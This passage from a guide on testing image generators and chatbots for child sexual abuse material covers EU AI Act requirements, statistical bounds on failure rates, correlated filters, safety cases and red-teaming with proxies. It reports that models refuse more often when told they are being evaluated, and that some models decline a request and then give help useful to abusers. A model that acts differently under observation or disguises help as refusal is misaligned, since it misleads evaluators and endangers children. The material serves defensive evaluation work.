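| US hotline | Yes | Yes | No |
| US police | Yes | Yes | Yes |
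| UK authorised tester | For testing, under conditions | Only in connection with testing, under conditions | For testing, under conditions |
| Tester in an EU country | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |

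## Decide what must be shown and how strong the evidence must be

A test result means little until the developer has decided what result would be good enough. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has set part of that standard. Article 5(1)(bb) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, and whether the ban applies to a general-purpose image generator depends largely on the quality of its safeguards. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a summary by the international network of hotlines, stresses that this is not a blanket ban on image generators. The ban can also apply to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there.

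Earlier EU rules left a gap in regulating AI nudification. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Digital Services Act governs only online platforms and search engines. The European Commission could apply it to Grok, a chatbot built into a social network, but not to a stand-alone nudify app. The AI Act already required labels on deepfakes, but labels do not stop people from making them.

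### What the ban covers

Under Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation, the ban should not stop providers, meaning those who develop a system and offer it to others, from developing technical capabilities. They may still build and study a capable model, but they have to defend the system they release, with its safeguards in place.

A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to generate CSAM, whatever safeguards the system has. A provider also breaks the ban if CSAM is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of an ordinary system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Nearly all mainstream developers need to consider only the second case.

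The ban on use is narrower and applies only to deployers who use a system for the purpose of making CSAM, so accidental generation is not a breach. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so criminal law still has to deal with those offenders.

The ban takes its definition of CSAM from the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which covers visual depictions and live performances. The definition includes wholly synthetic images, and the child need not be identifiable. But a chatbot that gives grooming advice or holds a sexual conversation with a child produces only text, so the ban does not appear to cover it. A developer could therefore comply with the ban without showing anything about how its chatbot interacts with children.

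### When an outcome is foreseeable and reproducible

An authority would judge whether CSAM is a foreseeable outcome by looking at the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and features. Few developers of capable image generators could credibly claim they did not foresee this, because offenders have misused such models for years. Most disputes will therefore probably concern the other parts of the test.

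"Reproducible" seems to exclude a freak result that nobody can obtain again. It is less clear whether it covers a request that works only occasionally, which can happen because image generators produce a different picture each time. If a request produces an illegal image once in 100 attempts on average, someone who repeats it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). The law sets no minimum success rate, but it would be odd to call this outcome irreproducible when the user only has to repeat the request.

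The outcome must also be possible "without requiring significant technical modification". Rewording a request is clearly not a significant modification, and retraining a model on a large new collection of images probably is. Adding a ready-made adaptor is harder to classify, because it takes the user little effort but may have taken somebody else a lot of work to make. If adding one counts as significant, the developer of the original model escapes responsibility for a very common way of making CSAM. If it doesn't, many open-weight image generators may be in breach, because their developers cannot stop people from adding adaptors.

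Developers of open-weight models cannot yet be sure where their responsibility under the AI Act's ban starts. The Act treats a model as a component of an AI system rather than a system in itself, so a bare file of parameters may fall outside the ban until someone adds an interface. But lawmakers evidently expected the ban to reach some open releases, since recital 12 mentions them.

### What makes a safeguard reasonable and adequate

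Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use:

- data cleaning and refusal training
- safe prompt design and controls on outputs
- filters and classifiers that run while people use the system
- restrictions on use and detection of abuse
- ways for people to report illegal content and have the provider act on it

A provider does not have to adopt all of these measures. Those it adopts must be reasonable for the specific system. To be adequate, they must both match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the system producing CSAM.

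The word "demonstrably" matters most for assurance, because a provider could install every filter on the list and still fall short if it had no evidence that they worked. Evidence from well-behaved users alone is also not enough, because the recital requires the provider to take account of known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways to get around the safeguards.

Article 5 is stricter than the recital. It calls for safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome and does not mention sufficiently reducing its likelihood. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot replace it, so a provider that aims only for a sufficient reduction takes some legal risk. Neither text specifies an acceptable failure rate or a minimum number of tests.

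Neither text names a document that sets out the state of the art. The protocol by Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for preventing AI-generated CSAM is a good candidate because it deals with this specific problem and comes from a specialist child-safety organisation and a government body with technical expertise. AISI's view that checks before release are not enough also fits the recital's list, which runs from training data to user reports.

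But the protocol is voluntary, and one of its two authors is part of a government outside the EU. An authority might give more weight to what leading developers do, or to a later European standard. The protocol can also become outdated as offenders change their methods. Even if an authority accepted it as the state of the art, following it would meet only half of the recital's definition of adequacy, because the provider would still have to demonstrate that the measures worked in its own system.

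### Correcting misuse after release

A provider's duties continue after release, because its safeguards must also "correct observed or reported misuse". Providers that keep control of a system, for example by offering it through a website, could be expected to track and report misuse as far as privacy law allows. Records of how quickly these providers noticed and fixed past weaknesses are important evidence.

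Corrections must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and recital 12 gives open-source releases as an example. This is realistic, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But the developers whose models offenders use most could face the weakest requirements. A sensible authority would compensate by expecting stronger evidence before an open release, when the developer can still decide not to publish. The authority could read the requirement that preventive measures suit the specific system as calling for this evidence, but it would not have to.

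### Fines and guidelines

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and people can complain to the authorities or go to court. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the limit is the higher figure for most companies, including "small mid-caps", which are slightly too big to count as medium-sized. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is the lower figure.

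| Company | Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | €10 billion | €700 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €35 million |
| Small company | €20 million | €1.4 million |

Taken literally, the rule for small companies means that a start-up with almost no revenue, which could be the maker of a new nudify app, faces almost no fine. The power to take a system off the market may be a better deterrent in such cases.

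When the ban took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies, which are open for consultation until 8 January 2027. Because the draft may change, the article and the recital are a firmer basis for planning tests. Developers would benefit most if the final version said what evidence makes a safeguard "demonstrably" effective and whether adding an adaptor counts as a significant modification. The guidelines will influence enforcement, but the courts will ultimately decide what the ban means.

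### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a developer sends n requests to its system and none of them produces a prohibited output. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians often rule out any failure rate that would give such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

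(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the answer is very close to 3/n.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A system that passes a thousand trials without a failure could still fail 3,000 times in a million similar requests. Showing that failures are as rare as one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The system's true failure rate may be lower than 0.3%, or even zero, but a thousand trials are too few to show it.

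A developer can easily make a test look larger than it is by repeating the same requests. If it runs 50 different requests 20 times each, the 1,000 results may not be independent. In the extreme case, where the wording of a request completely determines whether it succeeds, the developer has only 50 independent trials, and the bound is 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

The bound also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Developers usually need a classifier to check so many outputs, and if it catches only 80% of the bad ones, the bound after 1,000 apparently clean trials rises only slightly, from 0.3% to about 0.37%. But a classifier that always misses a particular kind of image could hide a serious weakness completely.

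One failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.47%. The developer should repair the weakness, but it then needs a fresh set of requests to claim the 0.3% bound, because the repair was designed to pass the original ones.

A provider also has to consider how much its system is used. For example, a service might receive 100 million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 seeks CSAM. If its safeguards failed on 0.3% of those 10,000 attempts, it would produce 30 illegal images a day. At the same failure rate, a service with a thousandth of the traffic would produce about one a month. That rate may be unacceptable for both services, but the larger one would need a much lower rate to produce as few illegal images as the smaller one.

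### When attackers choose the requests

The bound describes the average over requests like those in the test. It works reasonably well for accidents, but not for people who search for the requests most likely to succeed.

Suppose ten of a million possible requests always defeat the safeguard. A tester who tries 1,000 at random will miss all ten about 99% of the time and will report a failure rate of at most 0.3%. That bound is correct, since the true average is 0.001%, but anyone who knows one of the ten can succeed every time, and offenders share what they find. Even 100,000 random trials would miss all ten about 37% of the time.

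To measure resistance to deliberate abuse, the developer should test each known method separately instead of averaging the results. Suppose it tests 20 methods with 1,000 trials each and sees no failures. With 20 upper bounds on failure rates, the chance that at least one is wrong is higher, so each bound has to be looser if the developer wants to be 95% confident in all of them together. Dividing the allowed 5% error among the 20 methods gives a bound of about 6/n for each, where n is the number of trials per method, or 0.6% in this case.

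Testing a safeguard against 20 known methods of bypassing it gives useful evidence about those methods but almost none about others. For unknown methods, the best available measure is the effort spent looking for weaknesses: how many skilled people looked, how long they spent, what access and help they had, and when they found the first weakness. If five specialists find nothing in a week, a casual user is unlikely to succeed in an afternoon, but there is no sound way to convert that result into a probability that thousands of offenders will fail over the following year.

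### Two filters may share a blind spot

Developers often rely on several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a filter on requests and a filter on images each miss 1% of harmful attempts. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same attempt one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

If the errors are not independent, the calculation has to use the share of the first filter's misses that the second filter also misses:

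P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the second filter misses half of what gets past the first, the joint miss rate is 0.5%, fifty times the rate for independent filters. If both miss exactly the same attempts, the joint rate is 1% and the second filter adds nothing. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the joint rate to about 0.11%, eleven times the rate for independent filters.

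Different safeguards are likely to share some failures. Two classifiers may have the same training examples or underlying model, and both may struggle with a person whose age is hard to judge. Offenders increase the correlation by deliberately looking for attempts that get past every safeguard. Safeguards that use different information, such as the text of a request, the finished image and the history of the account, are less likely to fail together. If a developer trains one filter specifically on another's mistakes, the two can even miss fewer cases together than they would if their failures were independent.

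The developer can check this by running the second filter on the attempts that the first one missed, but the test requires many attempts. A first filter that misses 1% would let through 100 of 10,000 harmful attempts. Even if the second filter caught all 100, its miss rate on such cases could still be as high as 3% under the zero-failure bound, so the joint rate could be as high as 0.03%. To support a figure of 0.01%, the second filter would have to catch all of about 300 attempts that the first one missed, which would require about 30,000 harmful attempts at the start. For CSAM, few organisations may lawfully hold a collection of that size, let alone generate one. A claim that two filters together miss 0.01% therefore probably rests on an assumption of independence unless the developer can show otherwise.

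### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power face a similar problem, because they cannot, for example, let a reactor melt down to test its safety. They often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start with a claim, cite evidence and explain why the evidence supports the claim. In a good safety case, they also state what would prove it wrong.

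This invented example concerns a hosted image generator. The main claim is that the service, as offered to the public, very rarely produces CSAM by accident and resists the known methods of abuse, and that the developer fixes new weaknesses before many people can exploit them.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 varied, innocent requests with no failures | A higher rate would give a clean run less than 5% of the time | The requests differ from what real users ask for |
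| Known methods of abuse work less than 0.6% of the time | 1,000 clean proxy trials for each of 20 methods | The bound holds for all 20 together | The proxy is easier to block than real CSAM |
| The provider repairs new weaknesses within two days | Records of past repairs and unannounced drills | Recent performance is a fair guide to the next case | Offenders use a weakness that nobody reports |

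The second claim in the table has the most trials behind it but may be the least secure, because it depends entirely on whether the harmless stand-in behaves like the real thing. Another 100,000 trials would not show whether it does. The third claim depends on somebody noticing the weakness, so the provider might do better to spend money on detection than on faster repairs.

The example also omits a great deal, including chatbots that give advice to abusers. Its third claim would make no sense for an open-weight model, so a developer could not reuse the case for a different product just by changing the name.

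Safety cases have a poor record when the people writing them have already decided that the system is safe. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, a British inquiry found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI company about to launch a product is tempted to make the same assumption and has a commercial reason to do so. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should therefore look for flaws in the safety case. Article 5 does not require a safety case, but writing one would be a sensible way to prepare for an authority that asks how the safeguards "demonstrably" work.

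### Should developers have to offer guarantees?

Some would say that developers should not release a system unless they can guarantee it will not produce CSAM, since a single image can harm a child. The case for requiring such a guarantee is stronger here than for most AI risks, because offenders spread successful methods quickly and the law prevents most developers from finding and fixing failures in the usual way.

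Nobody knows how to give such a guarantee for a capable image generator. Testing cannot provide one, because the upper bound on the failure rate stays above zero even when no test fails. Existing methods for erasing a concept from a model cannot provide one either. Strictly requiring certainty would in practice ban general-purpose image generators. Someone could defend that policy, but they should do so openly instead of presenting it as a testing standard.

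The opposing view is that existing methods would be enough if developers applied them consistently. There are strong reasons for this view. Some of the worst failures, such as uncleaned training data, result from neglect, and debating perfect guarantees does not help a child whom an unused hash list could have protected. Regulators can also check quickly whether a developer has cleaned its data.

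But requiring consistency sets a standard for effort, and a developer can consistently use a filter that doesn't work. It also would not remove the legal barriers to direct testing. The EU has taken a position between these views, accepting some remaining risk but requiring the provider to demonstrate a result as well as follow good practice.

The amount of evidence required should depend mainly on whether the developer can correct mistakes after release. For a hosted model with good monitoring, it seems reasonable to accept well-designed tests, known methods and a proven ability to fix problems. An open-weight developer can't correct copies that users have already downloaded, so it should have to show before release that the model remains difficult to misuse after users remove the filters and modify it in common ways. If it can't show that, there is a strong case for offering the model only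 as a hosted service.

### The cost of blocking lawful use

A developer could prevent every illegal image by refusing every request, but even less extreme filters block more innocent people as they become stricter. These might include a doctor who needs an illustration of a childhood disease, a teacher preparing a lesson on puberty, or a survivor writing about abuse. Child-protection workers may be affected most, because their lawful requests can look very similar to an offender's.

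Adding filters can block more lawful requests. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of lawful requests, and either can block a request alone, together they will block 1.99% if their errors are independent but only 1% if they make the same errors. Independent errors also help the filters catch more abuse.

The EU's lawmakers acknowledged in Recital 14 that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They justified it partly on the ground that providers of ordinary systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes but wanted it designed not to catch legitimate uses.

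A provider can reduce the harm from false positives by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of which seek CSAM. A filter with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would stop 95 of them and about 10,000 lawful requests. Fewer than one blocked request in 100 would be abusive. Most people would probably accept that error rate to stop 95 attempts a day if users only had to rephrase a blocked request. But if the service closed the account behind every blocked request or reported its owner to the police, it would wrongly accuse thousands of people a day and overwhelm investigators with false leads.

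The provider can set a low threshold for refusing an image and a much higher one for suspending or reporting someone, with a trained person reviewing the case before either action. It should measure false positives separately for groups such as doctors and child-protection workers, because the service could be almost useless to them even if the overall rate is only 0.1%. A developer that reports how much abuse its filter catches should also report its false positives.

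## Test a hosted model without producing illegal material

A developer that hosts its own model controls every step between a user's request and the finished answer, so it can test each step separately, often without having the model produce anything illegal. It must first decide what counts as a failure.

### Write down the policy and the kinds of misuse

A ban on "sexual content involving children" leaves open whether a chatbot may explain grooming to a worried parent or help a novelist write about the aftermath of abuse. Unless the policy settles such cases, the score will partly reflect the opinions of whoever marks the answers. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-only child-safety test for which 30 parents marked chatbots' answers as acceptable or unacceptable. When a second parent marked the answers to 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed only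 78% of the time.

The developer then lists the kinds of misuse it will test. Thorn's *The Importance of Child Safety Red Teaming for Your AI Company* mentions images for sexual extortion and the mass production of CSAM and grooming conversations. Experience with real users adds less obvious kinds. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* reports that some people upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description of it, or make it part of a sexual role-play. Tests that cover only image generation would miss both.

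For each kind of misuse, the list should also cover the languages and formats the product accepts and how the user asks. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* suggests distinguishing requests that break the rules by accident, requests that break them openly and attempts to get round them. Running large numbers of ordinary requests is a good way to test for accidental violations, but testing attempts to get round the rules takes skilled people.

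### Choose tests that cannot produce CSAM

OpenAI's system card *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks the text and images going into the image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. In a service built like this, testers can disconnect the generator, send harmful requests to the first check and record which ones it blocks, all without producing a picture. They learn how often the first check misses a harmful request, but not what the generator would have drawn or whether the second check would have caught the picture.

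For a chatbot, testers can choose requests to which even the worst answer would be lawful. CAREBench leaves out requests for sexual descriptions of children and focuses on earlier steps towards abuse, such as impersonating an adult whom a child trusts or persuading a child to leave a monitored platform. Bad answers to these requests could be dangerous but would not be CSAM.

Some requests fall outside that safe area, because written sexual material about children is illegal in some countries. The developer could make the system stop after its first sentence, which usually shows whether the model is refusing. But this would miss cases where the model declines a request and then offers a "safer" alternative that is still useful to an abuser, which Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found happens often.

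Testers can also check the hash-matching system without any CSAM. They add the hash of a harmless picture to a test copy of the list, upload the picture, and see whether the service blocks it and alerts the right staff. A successful test shows that the parts are connected properly, but it doesn't measure how much real CSAM the list would catch.

Even a careful test can produce illegal material by accident. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) tells companies to settle their reporting procedure beforehand. The Coalition has also created a standard template for reporting such material to NCMEC. The template states that the file came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so that police don't waste time looking for one.

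### What refusals in text can show

CAREBench has 500 prompts in 12 categories. Eight cover people who use AI against children, and four cover children who use AI. A worker at an accredited American centre for abused children checked whether the grooming prompts were plausible and harmful, and a clinical psychologist reviewed the prompts about mental health.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues ran each prompt three times on seven leading models and averaged the results. The share of unacceptable answers ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 overall but still failed on 47% of the prompts about online grooming and exploitation. All seven models refuse the most obvious requests, yet their results differed widely, so a developer can learn a lot from a lawful text test.

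The test measures how often a model gives an unacceptable answer, rather than how much harm the answer could do. It uses only English prompts, each a single message with no earlier conversation.

Single-turn tests like this cost little to run and are easy to repeat, and every model receives the same requests. But a user can approach a harmful goal gradually, through messages that each look innocent. Multi-turn tests can catch this, though they make models harder to compare because the tester's next message depends on the model's last answer.

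Single-turn and multi-turn tests also produce different numbers for the same model. If a model handles each message correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it would make at least one mistake in 18% of conversations with 20 risky messages (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). Errors in a real conversation are unlikely to be independent, since a model that has gone along with one request may be more likely to go along with the next. Developers should therefore report the two results separately. A June 2026 system card from Anthropic has a separate section for each kind of test.

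Language, like length, can affect how often a model refuses. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares refusals of generally harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% of them in English and 63.8% in Kannada. Gemma-3-27B refused more in Kannada (93%) than in English (71.9%), so a developer can't assume that English is always the safest language.

In the same experiment, all four models refused more often in all six languages when the researchers told them they were being evaluated. Qwen3-32B's refusal rate rose to 91.5% in English and 88.9% in Kannada, which shrank the gap between the two languages from 17 percentage points to less than three. A test that a model can easily recognise may therefore miss the weakness it was meant to find. Testers should make their requests look like ordinary use and send them through the real product where that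 is lawful.

Tests also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because without them a developer could mistake a less useful model for a safer one. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a hypothetical model that gives every prompt the same one-line refusal, and it passed 99.9% of the time. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that accept images and text, found that child sexual exploitation was one of the two categories that most affected refusal rates, and that models were often too cautious on sensitive subjects.

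### Test each filter separately

If the developer tests only the whole service, it can miss a broken filter because a strong one blocks what the broken one lets through. Once offenders find a way past the strong filter, the broken one won't stop them. The developer therefore needs to test each filter separately, on both harmful and harmless examples, and record its recall and false positive rate.

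Some output filters combine two detectors, one for children and one for sexual content, and testers can try the child detector on ordinary, lawful photographs. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested child detectors this way on captioned pictures. Their best method using both picture and caption caught 93.9% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of those without. A filter that relied on this method could catch at most 93.9% of similar pictures, even if its sexual-content detector were perfect. The false alarms matter less, because the filter blocks a picture only when both detectors flag it.

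Published figures for detecting real CSAM are scarce and hard to compare. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collected error rates from companies that scan messages for child sexual abuse:

| Company | Error rate for 2024 | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Files flagged by hash matching that reviewers did not confirm as CSAM |
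| Meta | 0.12% (about 1,800 of 1.5 million) | Removed items that Meta restored after an appeal |
| Yubo, a social app | 13% | Automatic flags for new CSAM or grooming on which moderators took no action |

Meta's figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. Google's figure covers known files, which are much easier to recognise than new ones. Yubo's is probably a better guide to how hard it is to judge new material. None of the three figures measures recall, so readers cannot tell how much abuse the companies missed.

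The Commission also repeats a claim about Thorn's classifier that equates a precision of 99% with a false positive rate of 0.1%, two measures that are easily confused. Precision is the share of flagged files that are CSAM, and it depends on how common CSAM is in the files tested. If the classifier catches all the CSAM, the two figures match only when about 9% of the files are CSAM. Where CSAM is much rarer, the same false positive rate means a far lower precision. A developer should ask what mix of files a supplier used before relying on its precision figure.

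### Have a hotline run the classifier on real material

A hotline can lawfully hold CSAM, so it can run a developer's classifier on real material and send back only the totals. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut did this with the Polish hotline Dyżurnet in *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), sending their programs to an isolated server and never seeing the illegal images.

The test set had 7,688 images, mostly from public reports. Hotline staff had labelled them using a longer list of categories, which the researchers reduced to three: sexual activity, sexual posing and neutral. Many of the neutral images were difficult cases with nudity or mild erotica. The best classifier correctly classified 90.17% of the images as explicit or neutral. It did not estimate age, which a full CSAM detector would also have to do.

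An overall accuracy of 90% can hide lower accuracy on explicit images. In a comparison of slightly earlier versions, the best one correctly labelled only 74% of images of sexual activity and 79% of images of sexual posing. In some of these errors, the classifier confused the two explicit categories, so it would still have flagged the image. The results may also be a poor guide to accuracy on images of boys, who made up only 3% of the people marked in the images, compared with 45% for girls.

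The researchers could not look at the illegal images to see why the classifier had failed, but they could examine its mistakes on ordinary photographs, where it wrongly flagged people with food near their mouths and scenes with a bed. A hotline could help by returning totals for each age group, sex and type of image, and by describing groups of errors in words.

This work also gives a reason to doubt that adult pornography can substitute for CSAM. When the researchers first trained a classifier on adult pornography alone, it did worse on the hotline's images, although adding ordinary photographs improved it. Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* also argues that adult pornography "differs drastically" from CSAM. Thorn has an interest in saying so because it sells a classifier trained on confirmed CSAM, but the Polish result gives its argument some independent support.

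A developer of an image generator should ask a hotline to include AI-generated images in its test, because they may have different flaws from photographs. The hotline can still use only images it has received, not generate new ones with the developer's model, so the test doesn't measure how well the output filter recognises CSAM from the generator it is supposed to guard. An authorised tester could measure this. Hotline tests of different classifiers may also not be comparable because, as Kale and colleagues describe, there is no public benchmark.

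### Use proxies, but try hard to make them fail

To test the whole image service at once, the developer needs a lawful stand-in for CSAM. If the service prohibits all sexual images, testers can, for example, try to obtain sexual images of people who are unmistakably adults. If they succeed, the general filter for sexual content has failed. Separate child-safety filters might still stop CSAM, so the developer cannot conclude that the service would produce it.

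A clean result is also incomplete evidence, because a filter that recognises adult pornography may be worse at recognising CSAM. Another option is for the developer to ban a harmless combination of objects for the test and see whether testers can get the service to draw it. This carries less risk of accidentally producing illegal material, but a new ban may be much weaker than safeguards the developer has improved for years.

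The result depends heavily on the testers' method. In the experiment by Kale and colleagues with hair colour and eyeglasses, a model trained on 750 pictures of people in glasses combined glasses with blond hair about 0.1% of the time. A model trained on only 250 such pictures combined glasses with black hair more than 25% of the time, using a sampling method better at bringing out the combination. The first figure measures what a model tends to do, and the second comes closer to what it can do. A developer needs the first kind of figure to assess the risk of accidents. It needs the second to assess the risk of deliberate abuse, and testers won't get that figure from a casual attempt.

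### Recruit specialists and limit what they see

Ordinary security testers may know how to make a model misbehave but not how people abuse children. The Tech Coalition recommends adding child-safety specialists, moderators and lawyers to the team, who can judge which risks it may test directly and which it should test with a proxy. Few companies employ all of these experts, so some hire outsiders. Thorn offers red teaming based on different types of offender, and OpenAI is among its clients.

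People are better than automated tools at finding new weaknesses and noticing subtle ones. But they can't try enough requests to give a reliable failure rate, and they concentrate on where they expect trouble, so their results are not a representative sample. Automated tools can send thousands of requests across many languages and repeat them after every change. A sensible team uses both, with automated tools testing variations of each weakness a person finds to see how far it extends.

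Both can still miss what offenders do. Kale and colleagues warn that red-teaming prompts may not reflect offenders' real behaviour and that image generators are especially vulnerable to unusual requests. This is one reason to keep people involved, but the more a company relies on them, the more disturbing material they have to read, write or look at.

Review tools can reduce the strain on reviewers by blurring images until they choose to look. For CAREBench, language models wrote the prompts and the parents only marked text, so no parent had to invent a way to harm a child. The researchers knew the subject matter in advance and could withdraw at any time.

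Tests that never create an image are probably the best protection for red-teamers, because they remove much of the exposure instead of helping people cope with it. There is little evidence about which other protections work. Kale and colleagues point out that studying what protects red-teamers would require the cooperation of AI companies and their contractors, who may have little incentive to take part. Until such studies exist, companies have reason to keep shifts short, pay for counselling and let people leave the work without losing their jobs. Contractors need the same protection as employees, because companies may give them the worst of the work.

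### Check the automatic judge

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers usually have a program mark them. The simplest kind looks for phrases typical of a refusal. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a collection of test prompts in Kazakh, used one and found refusals in 25.3% of answers to prompts about child exploitation. Many of these prompts were written from the point of view of a child asking for protection, and refusing them would have been wrong, so the low rate does not necessarily mean the answers were unsafe. Searching for refusal phrases cannot separate helpful advice from help with a crime, and it could also count a polite Kazakh refusal as compliance.

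A detector that looks for refusal phrases would mistake an answer that declines and then helps anyway for a refusal. Language models make better judges because they can assess the whole answer. CAREBench has three of them score each answer from 1 to 5 and counts a weighted average of 1.7 or more as unacceptable. This low threshold is meant to catch answers that begin with a refusal and then give useful help.

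Krishna-Kumar and colleagues compared their judge with 1,021 human labels. On held-out answers labeled by parents, the judge agreed with the parents about as well as the parents agreed with each other. The judge's Cohen's kappa was 0.55 and the parents' was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable for a difficult task, but only moderate agreement.

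The three judges were also among the seven models tested, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, carried 70% of the weight. Both Claude models did well, which doesn't prove favouritism, and the human labels make a large bias less likely. Still, a developer comparing its model with competitors' should avoid using its own model as the main judge.

A developer can use a small human check to estimate how far to trust its judge. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers and flags 100 as failures. People could read those 100 and a random 300 of the other 9,900, which spares them 96% of the material. If they found no failures among the 300, the zero-failure bound would still allow for failures in about 1% of the unflagged answers, or 99 more. The real total could therefore be almost twice the reported one. Reading more answers would narrow the uncertainty but expose reviewers to more of the material, so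 the developer has to decide how much precision is worth the added exposure.

### Look behind the headline score

This invented scorecard is for a chatbot that accepts text and pictures. All 10,000 requests are harmful, so the chatbot should have refused every one.

| Type of request | Requests | Failures | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, text only | 7,000 | 7 | 99.9% |
| Other major languages, text only | 2,000 | 8 | 99.6% |
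| English, with a picture | 800 | 5 | 99.4% |
| One smaller language, with a picture | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| **All requests** | **10,000** | **100** | **99%** |

The developer could truthfully announce a 99% refusal rate even though someone who writes in the smaller language and attaches a picture would succeed 40% of the time. With three attempts, that person would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Once this person told others, the 99% figure would be of little use for predicting how often the model refuses.

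The overall score also depends on the mix of requests, so a developer can improve its score by not testing its weakest area. If the developer had sent 2,500 requests of each type, the same chatbot would have scored 89.7%. If it had left out the smaller language, the score would have been 99.8%.

Failures in real results cluster in a similar way. Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of CAREBench overall, but 10% of the prompts about sextortion and image-based abuse and 26% in a category about replacing a therapist.

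Breaking the results down by one feature at a time may not be enough. In the invented example, the refusal rate for all requests with pictures is 91.5%, which is worrying but much better than 60%. The developer has to look at language and format together to find the weakness. Ten kinds of misuse, 20 languages and four formats make 800 combinations. Testing each with 300 requests, enough to support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate if the model refuses them all, would take 240,000 requests.

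The developer can use fewer requests by starting with 20 for each combination, or 16,000 in all. This would almost certainly reveal a combination that fails 40% of the time, but it would have about a 36% chance of missing one that fails 5% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The developer can then test the suspicious combinations more thoroughly. It should use new requests, because the worst of 800 small samples will look bad partly by chance.

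The Tech Coalition warns against reading too much into the number of failures. For example, 500 harmful outputs would be a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% in 10 million. The number can also rise because a company tests harder or detects failures better. Companies would have a reason to look less carefully if the public punished them for every failure they reported.

This is good advice, though it comes from an association funded by technology companies, which would benefit if readers judged bad results less harshly. Good results need the same caution, because a company that reports very few failures may have a safe model or may have run an easy test. Readers can't tell which unless the company explains what it tested, how, and what it changed afterwards.

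### Fix the product, then keep testing

When a test finds a weakness, the developer can repair it by retraining the model, adjusting a filter, or changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). Changing the system prompt is quickest, but the repair covers only products that use that prompt.

Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* reports room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It says that updates to the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service largely dealt with the problems, and Anthropic promises to work on them in training for later models. Another company that builds a product on the same model with its own system prompt may not benefit from those updates.

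Developers therefore need to test the model alone and inside each product. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* says the company runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. That is a good way to test what training has achieved, but users use the whole product, including its filters, memory and search tools. A safe model can become less safe when a developer connects it to an unfiltered image tool, and a good filter can make up for a weakness in the model.

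After a repair, the team should rerun the old tests, try new requests of the same kind, and repeat the harmless requests to see whether the repair blocks more of them. It should also retest in other languages and formats, because a repair based on English examples may not work there.

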